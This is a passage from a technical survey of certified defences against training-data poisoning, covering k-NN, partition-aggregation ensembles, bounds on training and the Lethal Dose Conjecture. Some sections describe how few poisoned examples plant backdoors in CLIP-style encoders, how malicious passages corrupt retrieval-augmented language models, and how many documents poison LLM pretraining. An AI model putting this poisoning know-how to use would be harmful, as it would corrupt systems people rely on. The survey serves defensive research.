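The k-NN certificate requires only a vote in which each poisoned example can change few votes. The defender doesn't need to know which inputs the poison will affect. Deep learning can meet this requirement in two ways. The defender can run k-NN on the features of a trained network, which is accurate, but the guarantee doesn't cover the network itself. Alternatively, the defender can train many networks on separate parts of the data and take a majority vote of their predictions. The guarantee then covers the whole system, but each network has little training data.

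### k-NN on a frozen encoder

The k-NN theorem only requires that the attacker can't change the distances between clean examples. A frozen encoder meets this requirement because it gives a picture the same coordinates whatever the attacker adds to the labelled data. The theorem then applies with no approximation for the network.

Jia and colleagues tried this with CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. On CIFAR-10, with k = 5,000 and a poisoning size of 500, switching from HOG features to CLIP's raised the certified accuracy of k-NN by 43.0 percentage points. Presumably CLIP puts pictures of the same kind of object closer together, so more of the 5,000 neighbours have the right label. A poisoning size of 500 is realistic, since the gradient matching attacks on CIFAR-10 altered that many images.

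### What if the encoder is poisoned?

The guarantee doesn't cover the 400 million pairs that determined the distances, and Jia and colleagues simply assume that nobody poisoned them.

That is a big assumption for an encoder trained on web data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained encoders of the same type as CLIP on 3 million captioned images. Poisoning 300 of the images (0.01%) was enough to plant a backdoor, and poisoning about three was enough to make the model mislabel one chosen picture. By the earlier estimate, an attacker could have poisoned the same share of LAION-400M for about $60. Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) showed in *PoisonedEncoder* that attackers can also poison encoders trained on unlabelled images without captions.

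Suppose a backdoored encoder gives any picture with a small patch the features of an aeroplane. A defender runs k-NN on these features with k = 101, using only clean, correctly labelled images. When the defender classifies a patched picture of a frog, all 101 neighbours are aeroplanes. The certificate correctly guarantees that 50 poisoned examples in the labelled data could not change this prediction. But the prediction is wrong because of the backdoor in the encoder, which the attacker planted without touching the labelled data.

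### Language models that look up documents

Some language-model systems use nearest-neighbour lookup. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an encoder turns the user's question and every document in a database into points, and the language model receives the closest documents along with the question. The attacker adds documents to the database, which needn't be part of any model's training data. The lookup is the same as in k-NN, but the language model reads all the retrieved documents together instead of taking a majority vote, so a single bad one can determine the answer.

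*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) restores the vote. In its defence, RobustRAG, the language model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and the answers are then combined, by majority vote if the question is multiple-choice. The certificate assumes that the attacker inserts some number of passages, which push out the same number of the lowest-ranked ones. An answer still wins if its lead among the remaining passages is larger than the number of inserted passages, by almost exactly the same argument as for k-NN.

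Votes are harder to count when the answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It then keeps the common keywords and asks the model to answer from those alone. A malicious passage can add only one to any keyword's count, so Xiang and colleagues can list every set of keywords that could be kept and check the answer the model gives from each.

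With one malicious passage among ten, they certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. Without an attack, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 78–81%. With five malicious passages out of ten, they could certify no answers. Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as with ordinary RAG.

The defence covers only what happens after retrieval. An attacker who can get five documents close enough to a question to be retrieved defeats a ten-passage vote, however many documents the database holds, as with k-NN when k is fixed. Xiang and colleagues argue that a good search engine makes this difficult, which is plausible for popular questions but less so for obscure ones. Other defences, such as those in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), target the retrieval stage.

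Newer methods try to keep more of what the documents contain, but their guarantees need extra assumptions. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object that RobustRAG loses too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or word probabilities. Their system gets an answer from each document, uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. This is the party problem again, with documents as guests, but solving it for 20 documents takes only milliseconds. The guarantee requires that at most a fifth of the documents be malicious and that the contradiction detector rarely make mistakes. Even then the guarantee is probabilistic, and the chance of failure becomes small only when there are many documents.

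In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how much each document shifts the internal state of a separate encoder, and drop the documents that disagree with the majority. Their proof assumes that fewer than half of the documents are poisoned and that every poisoned document is clearly separated from the clean ones in the encoder's space. They acknowledge that not every false document will be clearly separated.

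Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, prove a limit on how far poison can move the combined representation of the documents. A small movement could still change the answer, so the limit doesn't guarantee the answer. The method also compares sets of documents instead of single ones, and more than half of the sets must be free of poison. If it compares all 45 pairs from ten documents, two poisoned documents leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. A simple vote among ten documents could survive three poisoned ones if the other seven agreed.

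### Many networks, each with its own data

Levine and Feizi (2020) certify deep networks against arbitrary poison without trusting any encoder. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), divides the training set into separate parts, trains one base model from scratch on each, and returns the label with the most votes. Adding or removing a training example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. The proof makes no assumptions about how the networks learn, so it holds even if a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a base model.

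To keep the other votes fixed, Levine and Feizi assign each image to a part using a number computed from that image alone, which in their experiments is the sum of its pixel values. If DPA assigned images by their position in a list, one insertion near the top could move every later image to a different part and change all the votes. Levine and Feizi also sort the images within each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same data always produce the same network.

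The certificate uses the same formula as for k-NN, with base models in place of neighbours. Suppose 500 base models vote on a picture, 300 for "frog" and 120 for "cat", with the rest split among other labels. The lead is 180, and each changed vote can reduce it by two, so the prediction tolerates 90 insertions or removals if "frog" wins ties and 89 if it doesn't. An altered training image may move to a different part and so change two votes, which means the prediction tolerates only about 45 alterations. In k-NN, the same lead would tolerate about 90.

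The table shows results from Levine and Feizi's 2020 experiments. Its last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. With 500 base models, each is trained on only 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, or about ten per class.

| Dataset | Base models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or removals tolerated |
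|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting works well on MNIST, where networks that are each right only half the time reach 93.4% accuracy together. On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is far too small to cover the attacks described earlier, which alter 500 images. The best setting there tolerates four alterations, or nine insertions or removals, and is 70.2% accurate, while an ordinary ResNet-18 gets over 90%. The table also suggests that a vote of 300 to 120 among 500 models would be unusually good, since on average only a quarter to a third of them would be right.

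The vote also protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

Using DPA to pretrain a large language model looks hopeless. To tolerate the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, a defender would need at least 500 base models, even if the models always agreed. Splitting the training text of their 13-billion-parameter model 500 ways would leave each base model enough text for only 26 million parameters, at the same ratio of text to parameters.

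### Letting the parts overlap

Bagging, an older way to build an ensemble, trains each base model on a random sample of the data. The samples can overlap, so one poisoned example may affect several models, but a defender can calculate what share of all possible samples contain poison. Suppose each sample has 20 random MNIST images and an attacker has altered 1,000 of the 60,000. The chance that a sample contains at least one altered image is 1 − (59/60)^20, or about 28.5%. In the worst case, that share of the votes moves from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than about 57 percentage points.

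Nobody can train a network on every possible sample, so the defender trains perhaps 1,000 networks and estimates the vote from them. Each certificate then holds only with high probability, and the chance that at least one is wrong grows as the system handles more inputs. Bagging also did worse than DPA in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022). On CIFAR-10, DPA certified about 46% of test images against 10 poisoned examples and 34% against 20, while methods based on random samples certified less than 40% against 10 and less than 25% against 20. The comparison is slightly unfair to bagging because its certificates covered a somewhat broader range of attacks.

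Wang and colleagues' own method, Finite Aggregation, lets the parts overlap without using random samples. It cuts the data into smaller pieces than DPA does and gives each piece to d base models. It trains d times as many models as DPA, and each still sees as much data. It improves on DPA by taking into account how the d models that share a piece currently vote. Suppose d is 3 and a poisoned example reaches two models that vote "cat" and one that already votes "dog". An attacker who wants "dog" can gain nothing from the third model, so the example can reduce the lead of "cat" by at most four votes, whereas DPA's reasoning would allow for six. The certificate adds up the possible vote losses from the pieces where poison would do the most damage and checks whether the lead survives.

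With d = 32, certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a dataset of German traffic signs, and accuracy on clean data barely changed. These gains are modest for a method that trains 32 times as many networks as DPA. Training the 38,400 networks for MNIST would take a single GPU about nine days at the speed Levine and Feizi report, compared with under seven hours for DPA.

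All these numbers are calculated, like the basic k-NN certificate, as if the attacker could use the whole poisoning size against each test image separately. Wang and colleagues calculated how many test images a single insertion or removal could affect at once. This raised the certified accuracy of DPA with 50 models on CIFAR-10 from 67.9% to 68.8%. The calculation is too slow for larger poisoning sizes.

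### Are nearest neighbours better than ensembles?

Jia and colleagues compared k-NN and rNN with bagging and DPA, adjusting the settings so that all four had similar accuracy on clean data. On MNIST at a poisoning size of 1,000, rNN's certified accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher than bagging's and 40.8 points higher than DPA's.

rNN's lead over DPA depends heavily on how one counts poisoned images. The DPA ensemble had 2,500 base models, and 1,000 alterations could change the votes of 2,000 of them. That is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote, so DPA must have had a certified accuracy of zero. rNN's 40.8-point lead is then its whole certified accuracy, which puts bagging at 17.9%. Against an attacker who can only insert images, the same DPA ensemble could in principle certify predictions for up to 1,250 insertions. Joint certification contributed 15.1 points to rNN's lead over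 bagging, which would otherwise have been about 8 points.

The nearest-neighbour classifiers also used hand-designed HOG features, while each network in DPA had to learn its own features from a few images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) based its reply on this difference. It built a DPA ensemble for CIFAR-10 from rNN classifiers on HOG features, each of which abstained if it had no training image within the radius. This ensemble was about as robust as k-NN and rNN had been in the original comparison.

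This makes sense because rNN is close to a special case of DPA. If every part of the data contained one image, each base model would vote for that image's label when the image was within the radius of the test input, and abstain otherwise. The ensemble's vote would then be the ordinary rNN vote over the whole training set.

So the advantage on CIFAR-10 seems to have come from the features rather than from a better way of voting. The reply doesn't quite isolate the effect of the features, since Wang and colleagues replaced the networks with rNN at the same time. Joint certification and the more favourable treatment of alterations also remain advantages of rNN. But the reply does show that the original comparison was partly between a method with useful information about images built in and one without it.

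### Giving the ensemble a better start

If the features matter this much, helping the base models learn more from less data can improve the ensemble. Wang and colleagues used stronger data augmentation, which let base models on CIFAR-10 reach the same accuracy with half as many images. They could then train twice as many models, which roughly doubled the number of poisoned examples the ensemble tolerated at similar certified accuracy. On the traffic signs, that number more than tripled. Each base model needed three to five times as many passes through its data. They also argue, from a conjecture about the limits of any defence, that DPA is close to optimal when its base models learn efficiently enough.

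A shared encoder helps far more but weakens the guarantee. Levine and Feizi also tested a version of DPA for attackers who can only flip labels. It trains one encoder on all the images without their labels, then gives each base model the encoder's features and a small share of the labels. With 1,000 base models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate, compared with 44.5% for networks trained from scratch. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and would provably stay correct if 392 labels were flipped. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can alter the images, because they could poison the encoder that all the base models share.

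DPA also assumes that one flipped label is enough to change any base model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* works out how many flips each base model can withstand, and uses this to find the fewest flips that would change enough votes to reverse the result. Suppose 11 models vote 6 to 5. DPA certifies nothing, because one changed vote reverses the result. But if every model on the winning side needs at least 30 flipped labels to change its vote, the prediction withstands up to 29 flips.

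Counted this way, an ensemble may not need so many models. For one type of very wide network on CIFAR-10, ten base models tolerated a median of 219 flipped labels on correctly classified images, compared with 173 for 1,000 base models. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than any ensemble. These results don't show that ten models are best overall, because Levine and Feizi's 1,000 simpler models had already tolerated 392 flips on CIFAR-10.

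The main results also apply to infinitely wide networks trained on features from an encoder that the attacker hasn't touched. The same 2026 paper still describes training on separate parts of the data as the state of the art against attackers who can add or alter images.

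## Can the training of a single network be certified?

Researchers can certify the training of a single network, but so far only for small or very simplified networks, or against limited kinds of poison. In an ensemble, a poisoned example affects only one base model, but in a single network it can affect every later step of training. If an attacker changes one photograph in the first batch (the group of examples used for one training step), the weights end up slightly different. Every clean photograph in the second batch then produces a slightly different gradient, and so on until training ends, so a certificate has to cover every path that training could take.

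A sound certificate never overstates the poisoning size that a prediction tolerates, but it may understate it. An exact certificate gives the largest size the prediction tolerates, as the k-NN vote count does for label flips.

### An interval for every weight

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents abstract gradient training, a method that follows all possible training paths at once. For each weight, it keeps an interval that contains the weight's value under every permitted poisoning.

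The intervals start with zero width, because the starting weights are known. For each batch, the method finds the lowest and highest gradient that each example could produce, given any weights in the current intervals. If the attacker can poison n examples per batch, the method assumes, separately for each weight, that they are the n that could do the most harm, and moves the ends of that weight's interval accordingly. After training, it runs a test input through the network with intervals in place of weights. It certifies the prediction if the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

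A model with one weight w shows how the intervals widen. Its output for an input x is wx. Ten training examples all have x = 1 and the label 1, and training minimises half the mean squared error, so the gradient is w minus the average label. An attacker can change one label by up to 1, so the average label can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The weight starts at 0, and each step subtracts half the gradient.

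| Steps | Weight without poison | Weights an attacker can reach | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.64 to 1.11 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.89 to 1.08 | −0.05 to 2.02 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.10 | −4.67 to 6.67 |

After six steps the interval includes negative weights, so the method can't certify even that the output for x = 1 is positive. Yet no permitted attack gets the weight below 0.89. The bounds first become too loose at the second step, where the method combines the lowest possible weight, 0.45, with the gradient that belongs to the highest, 0.55, although no real training run has both. In a real run, a weight that is too high produces a gradient that pulls it back down, but the intervals don't record which gradient belongs to which weight.

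The intervals also widen from layer to layer in a network, so the method works best with large batches and very short training. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues reduced each image to 32 numbers and trained for only three steps, each using all 60,000 images.

The method covers flipped labels, small changes to inputs, and backdoors. It also covers arbitrary replacements if training clips the gradients, which caps how much any one example can change a weight. The limit n applies to each batch, so the attacker can poison more than n examples over several batches.

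The larger tests trained only the last layers of a network. In one, the researchers took a network that could tell healthy retinal scans from diseased ones and trained it further on a rare disease. Each batch of 6,000 scans included 3,000 of the new disease, whose labels the attacker could change. The certified accuracy stayed above the network's original accuracy until about 600 of those labels per batch could be wrong. The largest network, which predicts steering angles from road images, had four convolutional layers followed by the dense layers that the researchers retrained.

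### Solving the whole training run

The intervals are loose because the method treats each step separately. Mixed-integer programming, which finds the best solution to a problem where some variables must be whole numbers, can avoid this. For instance, a variable can be 1 if the attacker has changed a particular example and 0 if not. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses mixed-integer programming to tighten the bounds during training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole of training and testing into one such problem.

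Their program has variables for the attacker's changes and for the weights after every step, and equations that link each step to the one before, so an impossible combination like the one in the example above can't occur. The solver looks for successful attacks, which show how much damage is possible, and lowers an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do. When the most damaging attack it has found reaches the upper limit, that is the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

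Certifying a network's training takes a great deal of computation. All the tests used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver proved the exact worst case within an hour only when at most five labels were flipped. For very small numbers of flips, part of the program can retrain the model on every possible choice of labels to flip, but the number of choices grows quickly, from about 3.9 million for four flips among 100 labels to about 1.2 billion for six.

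Both this method and the intervals certify one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. A poisoned example must also take the exact place of the one it replaces, because an extra example could shift all the later ones into different batches.

### Certifying the kernel instead

A third approach avoids following the training steps. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses its neural tangent kernel. For two labels, +1 and −1, the prediction for a test input t is the sign of

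α₁y₁K(t, x₁) + … + α_n y_n K(t, x_n), where each α is between 0 and C.

The setting C limits how much any one example can count. The values of α that training would produce satisfy a known list of equations and inequalities. Replacing "train on the poisoned data" with that list turns the attacker's two-level problem into a single-level one for a mixed-integer solver.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, did this for attackers who slightly alter the inputs but not the labels. They applied it to graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The computation the solver needs grows quickly with the number of labelled examples, and they used only 10 to 40 per class. They could certify some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter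 every labelled node. A certificate against arbitrary changes would be worthless in that case, since the attacker could replace the entire labelled set.

For flipped labels, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* gives an exact answer in the infinite-width limit. On a citation dataset with two classes and 20 labelled papers, the most robust graph network had a certified accuracy of 79.1% against a single flipped label. GraphSAGE, another popular design, had 52.8%, and a network that ignored the citations had 22.7%. With four flips, no prediction can be certified separately. But when the predictions are certified jointly, which assumes the attacker must use the same four flips against all the test papers, more than 40% can be certified in each of the graph networks shown. Joint certification improves the guarantee for rNN in the same way.

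*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* makes the problem far easier by choosing a small C. If

C · (|K(x_i, x₁)| + … + |K(x_i, x_n)|) ≤ 1 for every training example x_i,

then training sets every α to C, whatever the labels are. The prediction becomes a vote in which each training example's weight is its similarity to the test input. The paper itself points out that one can read such models as weighted nearest-neighbour classifiers.

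The best attack is now easy to find. Suppose the examples labelled +1 have weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and those labelled −1 have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The +1 side leads by 2.0. Flipping a +1 label reduces the lead by twice the example's weight. Flipping the heaviest example therefore leaves a lead of 0.2, and flipping the next heaviest as well overturns the prediction, so the prediction withstands any one flip but not any two. For larger datasets, one sorts the examples by their effect, largest first, and counts how many flips it takes to overturn the prediction.

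This method scales to all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and certifies some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the data. But the network has only one hidden layer, which is infinitely wide and has no activation function, so it can compute only linear functions of its inputs. Those inputs are features from SimCLR, an encoder trained without labels, which the attacker is assumed unable to change.

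With high probability, the outputs of a real network, which has finite width w, differ from those of the kernel method by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. Without the constant, this bound is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. A certificate carries over to the network only if the score exceeds the difference by enough, so at ordinary widths it may not carry over.

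### Adding noise

Noise can also limit the influence of individual examples. Differential privacy, designed to protect personal data, requires a randomised training method to behave almost identically when one example changes. In its simplest form, no outcome can become more than e^ε times as likely. (The full definition, which Sosnin and colleagues give in their 2025 paper, also allows a small probability δ of failure.)

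Applying the definition r times gives a certificate. Suppose training on clean data produces a model that labels a picture "frog" with probability p. After r changes, that probability is at least p·e^(−rε), and the probability of any other label is at most (1 − p)·e^(rε). "Frog" therefore remains the most likely label if

r < ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2ε).

With p = 0.9, the guarantee tolerates one poisoned example if ε is 1, and ten if ε is 0.1. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee holds for arbitrary changes and for networks of any size, but it applies to the most likely label over many training runs. The defender has to train many models to estimate p, and any one of them may still be wrong.

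Randomized smoothing adds noise to the data instead. In the version for label flips, which Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2020, each training label changes at random with probability q. If p is now an upper limit on the probability that this noise changes the prediction, the certificate allows

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))

flipped labels. With p = 0.01, that is none for q = 0.1 but 19 for q = 0.4. The catch is that a model trained with 40% of its labels changed at random will rarely be so consistent. For linear models, a formula supplies p without any repeated training. The formula does not cover deep networks, and smoothing methods that do apply to them generally have to estimate the probabilities from samples. Gosch and colleagues list several such methods, including some for backdoors, and class them as probabilistic.

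### Fine-tuned language models

Certificates have recently been extended to language models, though only for small amounts of poison. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certified that an AI agent's tool calls remain valid when an attacker poisons 0.5% of the data. In other tests, it certified that over 90% of outputs remain valid against nine poisoned examples, over stretches of at least 20 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, was much more secure than direct preference optimization, which trains on people's choices between answers. Fine-tuning only part of the model made the method faster but weakened the guarantees.

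Nine examples is not many, given that ten were often enough to plant a behaviour in the PoisonForge experiments. The attacks and models differ, so the result doesn't contradict the certificates, but it suggests that defenders would want a larger margin.

### Loose bounds or fragile networks?

When a method fails to certify a prediction, either an attack exists or the bound is too loose. Attacking the same model can help to tell which, though a gap between the attack's results and the bound can also mean that the attack was weak.

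For the weight intervals, much of the gap between the bound and the damage attacks cause seems to come from the bound being loose. In 2024, Sosnin and colleagues attacked a model of household electricity use by slightly altering 2,000 examples in each batch of 10,000. The poisoned weights stayed close to the clean ones, while the intervals grew much wider. They also replaced examples with copies of a target input that had random labels, much as one might attack k-NN, and the damage again fell short of the bound. Both attacks were simple, so a better one might close some of the gap.

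Other comparisons support the same conclusion. The 2026 study that solves the whole training run reports that earlier bounding methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in every setting it tested. Its datasets were smaller than those the methods were built for, so each poisoned example made up a larger share of the batch. On CIFAR-10, the exact kernel certificate did much better than the interval method when both used SimCLR features. The two models weren't identical, but both were linear in those features.

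Gosch and colleagues tested their bounds with an attack that follows gradients through the training problem. The bounds were close to the attack's results for small changes to the inputs and looser for large ones. They probably lose precision because they bound each similarity in the kernel separately, even though altering one input changes many similarities together.

Some networks really are fragile, though. The exact certificate for graph networks is tight in the infinite-width limit, so when it fails to certify a prediction, some set of label flips changes that prediction. On a small social network called Karate Club, flipping one label cut a graph network's accuracy by 50%. On the retinal scans, even random mislabelling lowered accuracy considerably.

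### Does any of this match k-NN?

None of the methods covered here certifies an ordinarily trained deep network against as much poison as k-NN withstands on the same task. The table shows what each has achieved.

| Method | Attacker | Largest model and data | Poison certified | Cost in accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight intervals | Flipped labels, altered or replaced examples | Last layers of a driving network | About 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 (retinal scans) | Short training, plus clipping for replaced examples | 1.3 to 10 times normal training per step |
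| Whole run solved exactly | The same | One linear layer, 320 examples | Five flips among 100 labels, solved exactly | None | Up to an hour per problem |
| Kernel, altered inputs | Small changes to inputs, backdoors | Infinitely wide graph networks, 40 labels per class | Small changes to all labelled nodes | Little from the choice of C | Can grow exponentially with the number of labels |
| Kernel, exact for flips | Flipped labels | Infinitely wide graph networks, 20 labels per class | Three flips among 20 labels, for some predictions | None beyond the infinite-width assumption | Can grow exponentially with the number of labels |
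| Kernel with small C | Flipped labels | One infinitely wide layer on frozen features, 50,000 images | 1,000 flips, for some predictions | Small | Sorting the examples for each rival label |

The closest thing to a direct comparison on MNIST is between Sosnin and colleagues' interval method and Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 base models. Sosnin and colleagues found no setting in which their method did better against label flips. But it needs only one model, and it analyses training as it is instead of replacing it with a vote.

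On CIFAR-10 the fairest comparison is between k-NN and the wide network with a small C, since both use frozen features. With CLIP's features, k-NN certified at least 43% of test images against 500 arbitrarily poisoned examples, and therefore also against 500 label flips. The wide network certified some images against 1,000 flips, but that guarantee doesn't cover inserted or altered images. The two classifiers also used different encoders, so these figures don't show which would tolerate more flips on the same features.

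Whether the training of a single network can be certified would depend largely on how evenly the network weights its training examples. Suppose 100 examples all vote for the same label. If they have equal weight, as in k-NN with k = 100, an attacker must flip 51 of them to give the other label a majority. If ten have a weight of 10 and the other 90 have a weight of 1, flipping those ten is enough. A network that relies heavily on a few similar examples is therefore easier to poison, for the same reason that k-NN is easier to poison when k is small.

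## Is there a limit on poison that binds every learner?

If some amount of poison defeated every possible learner, that limit would apply to both k-NN and deep networks. Wang and colleagues propose such a limit in their Lethal Dose Conjecture. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict a certain input's label correctly, no defence trained on N examples can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones.

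With N = 50,000 and n = 500, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned examples. Each input has its own n, so an easy input that needs only 20 clean examples would have a limit on the order of 2,500. Wang and colleagues expect handwritten 1s to be harder to poison than 6s, 8s and 9s for this reason.

A particular learner can tolerate far less poison than the limit allows. An 11-nearest-neighbour classifier never tolerates more than five poisoned examples, however large N/n is. Ordinary training of a deep network is not guaranteed to reach the limit either.

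### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose one training photograph in 500 shows a heron. In world A people label these photographs "heron", in world B they label them "stork", and everything else is the same. A learner can only distinguish the two worlds from a labelled heron photograph, so it needs on the order of 500 clean examples.

An attacker in world A can relabel every heron as a stork, which takes about 100 changes in a training set of 50,000. The poisoned set looks exactly like a clean one from world B. A learner that would get herons right in world B must therefore get them wrong in world A, and more computing power or a cleverer defence doesn't help.

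Wang and colleagues prove a general version of both steps. Let δ be the total variation distance between two distributions of labelled examples, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two. For the herons, δ is 1/500. With n clean examples, the chance that a learner gives a particular answer differs between the two distributions by at most nδ. An attacker can turn N examples from one distribution into N examples from the other by changing δN of them on average.

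### The proved cases

Wang and colleagues present proofs for three idealised tasks:

| Task | Clean examples needed | Poison that defeats every learner |
|---|---|---|
| Bijection uncovering, with k labels | On the order of k | About 2N/k relabelled |
| Instance memorization, with m inputs | On the order of m | About N/m removed |
| Isotropic Gaussians, with k classes | At least on the order of k/Δ | On the order of ΔN/k altered |

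In bijection uncovering, the learner can already sort photographs into piles by animal but doesn't know the animals' names. The attacker swaps two names throughout the training set. With 500 kinds of animal and 50,000 photographs, that means relabelling about 200 photographs.

In instance memorization, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner can only look up labels it has seen. The attacker deletes every copy of the target from the training data.

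In the Gaussian task, each class is a round cloud of points, and an input's correct label is the class whose centre is nearest. The attacker moves the second-nearest cloud until its centre is closer to the input than the first cloud's centre. Δ measures how much a cloud differs from a copy of itself shifted by the difference between the input's original distances to the two centres.

The proofs exclude learners that favour particular labels regardless of the training data. For the first two tasks, they require that swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps them in the learner's predictions. This is reasonable, since poison can't affect a learner that always answers "heron", but it also excludes a model that had already learned to recognise herons before this training began.

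### A problem with noisy labels

The proof for Gaussians has a gap when two centres are almost equally far from the input. The proof shows that n is at least on the order of k/Δ, but the conjecture requires n to be at most on that order. When Δ is small, a learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ² examples, because averaging noisy measurements reduces the error slowly.

The same problem seems to make the conjecture false for noisy labels. (The following calculation isn't from Wang and colleagues.) Suppose every training example is the same ambiguous scan, which doctors label "benign" 51% of the time and "malignant" 49% of the time. The best prediction is "benign". A majority vote needs about 4,100 clean labels to get this right 90% of the time, so if the conjecture were true, the limit for N = 50,000 would be on the order of 12 examples. But among 50,000 labels "benign" leads by about 1,000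 votes, so the attacker typically has to relabel about 500 examples to change the prediction.

A larger hidden constant wouldn't fix this. If the lead is a share g of the votes, n is on the order of 1/g², while the vote tolerates about gN/2 relabelled examples. The ratio of the tolerance to N/n therefore grows without limit as g shrinks. The conjecture can be true for such inputs only if its constant may depend on the task, but then it would be a very weak claim.

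It may still be true for inputs with a clear correct label, which probably include most photographs in the standard benchmarks. No general proof or published refutation seems to have appeared since 2022.

### What the experiment tested

In one experiment, better data augmentation doubled the certified robustness of Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on German traffic signs. This is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it may seem, because the new base models needed fewer images each, so the defender could train more of them and get more votes. The extra votes would strengthen DPA's certificate even if the conjecture were false.

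The conjecture adds that no other defence could do much better. By Wang and colleagues' approximation, DPA tolerates about

(p − q)N/(2n)

insertions or removals, where p and q are the shares of base models that vote for the winner and the runner-up. With N = 50,000 and n = 500, there are 100 base models. If 70% vote for the right label and 20% for the runner-up, the prediction tolerates about 25. That is within a constant factor of 100, which is all that Wang and colleagues mean when they call DPA asymptotically optimal. A defence that tolerated 100 would be four times as good and still consistent with the conjecture.

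The experiment didn't look for such a defence or run any attacks. The closest thing to a counterexample was that nearest-neighbour classifiers performed strongly compared with DPA, which seems to have been due to better features.

### Is the limit too pessimistic?

The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, argue that the conjecture can greatly overstate how much an attacker can lower overall accuracy by only inserting examples.

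One reason is that the limit applies to each input separately, whereas an indiscriminate attack must change many predictions with the same poison. Joint certification for rNN relies on this difference too.

Suya and colleagues illustrate the difference with CIFAR-10. DPA with 500 base models has a certified accuracy of zero at 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the data. But Gradient Canceling, the best indiscriminate attack they knew of, lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only about 14 percentage points with 3% poison. This comparison is suggestive at best, because even a unanimous vote of 500 models can't be certified beyond 250 changed votes, so the zero reflects a limit of the certification method. A better attack might also do more damage. Suya and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely that 0.5% poison could reduce accuracy to zero.

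They also point out that n is usually unknown and hard to estimate, and that the hidden constants can matter a lot in practice. An attack's effect also depends on things other than n. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, they let poisoned pixels take values up to three times the normal maximum. This left the clean data and n unchanged, but the poison now raised a linear classifier's error rate by 4.4 percentage points instead of 2.2.

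### A small share of poison can be too much

Learning theorists have proved similar limits, usually for a class of classifiers such as all linear ones. They call a class PAC-learnable if some learner, given enough clean data, can get its error as close to zero as desired whenever some classifier in the class labels everything correctly.

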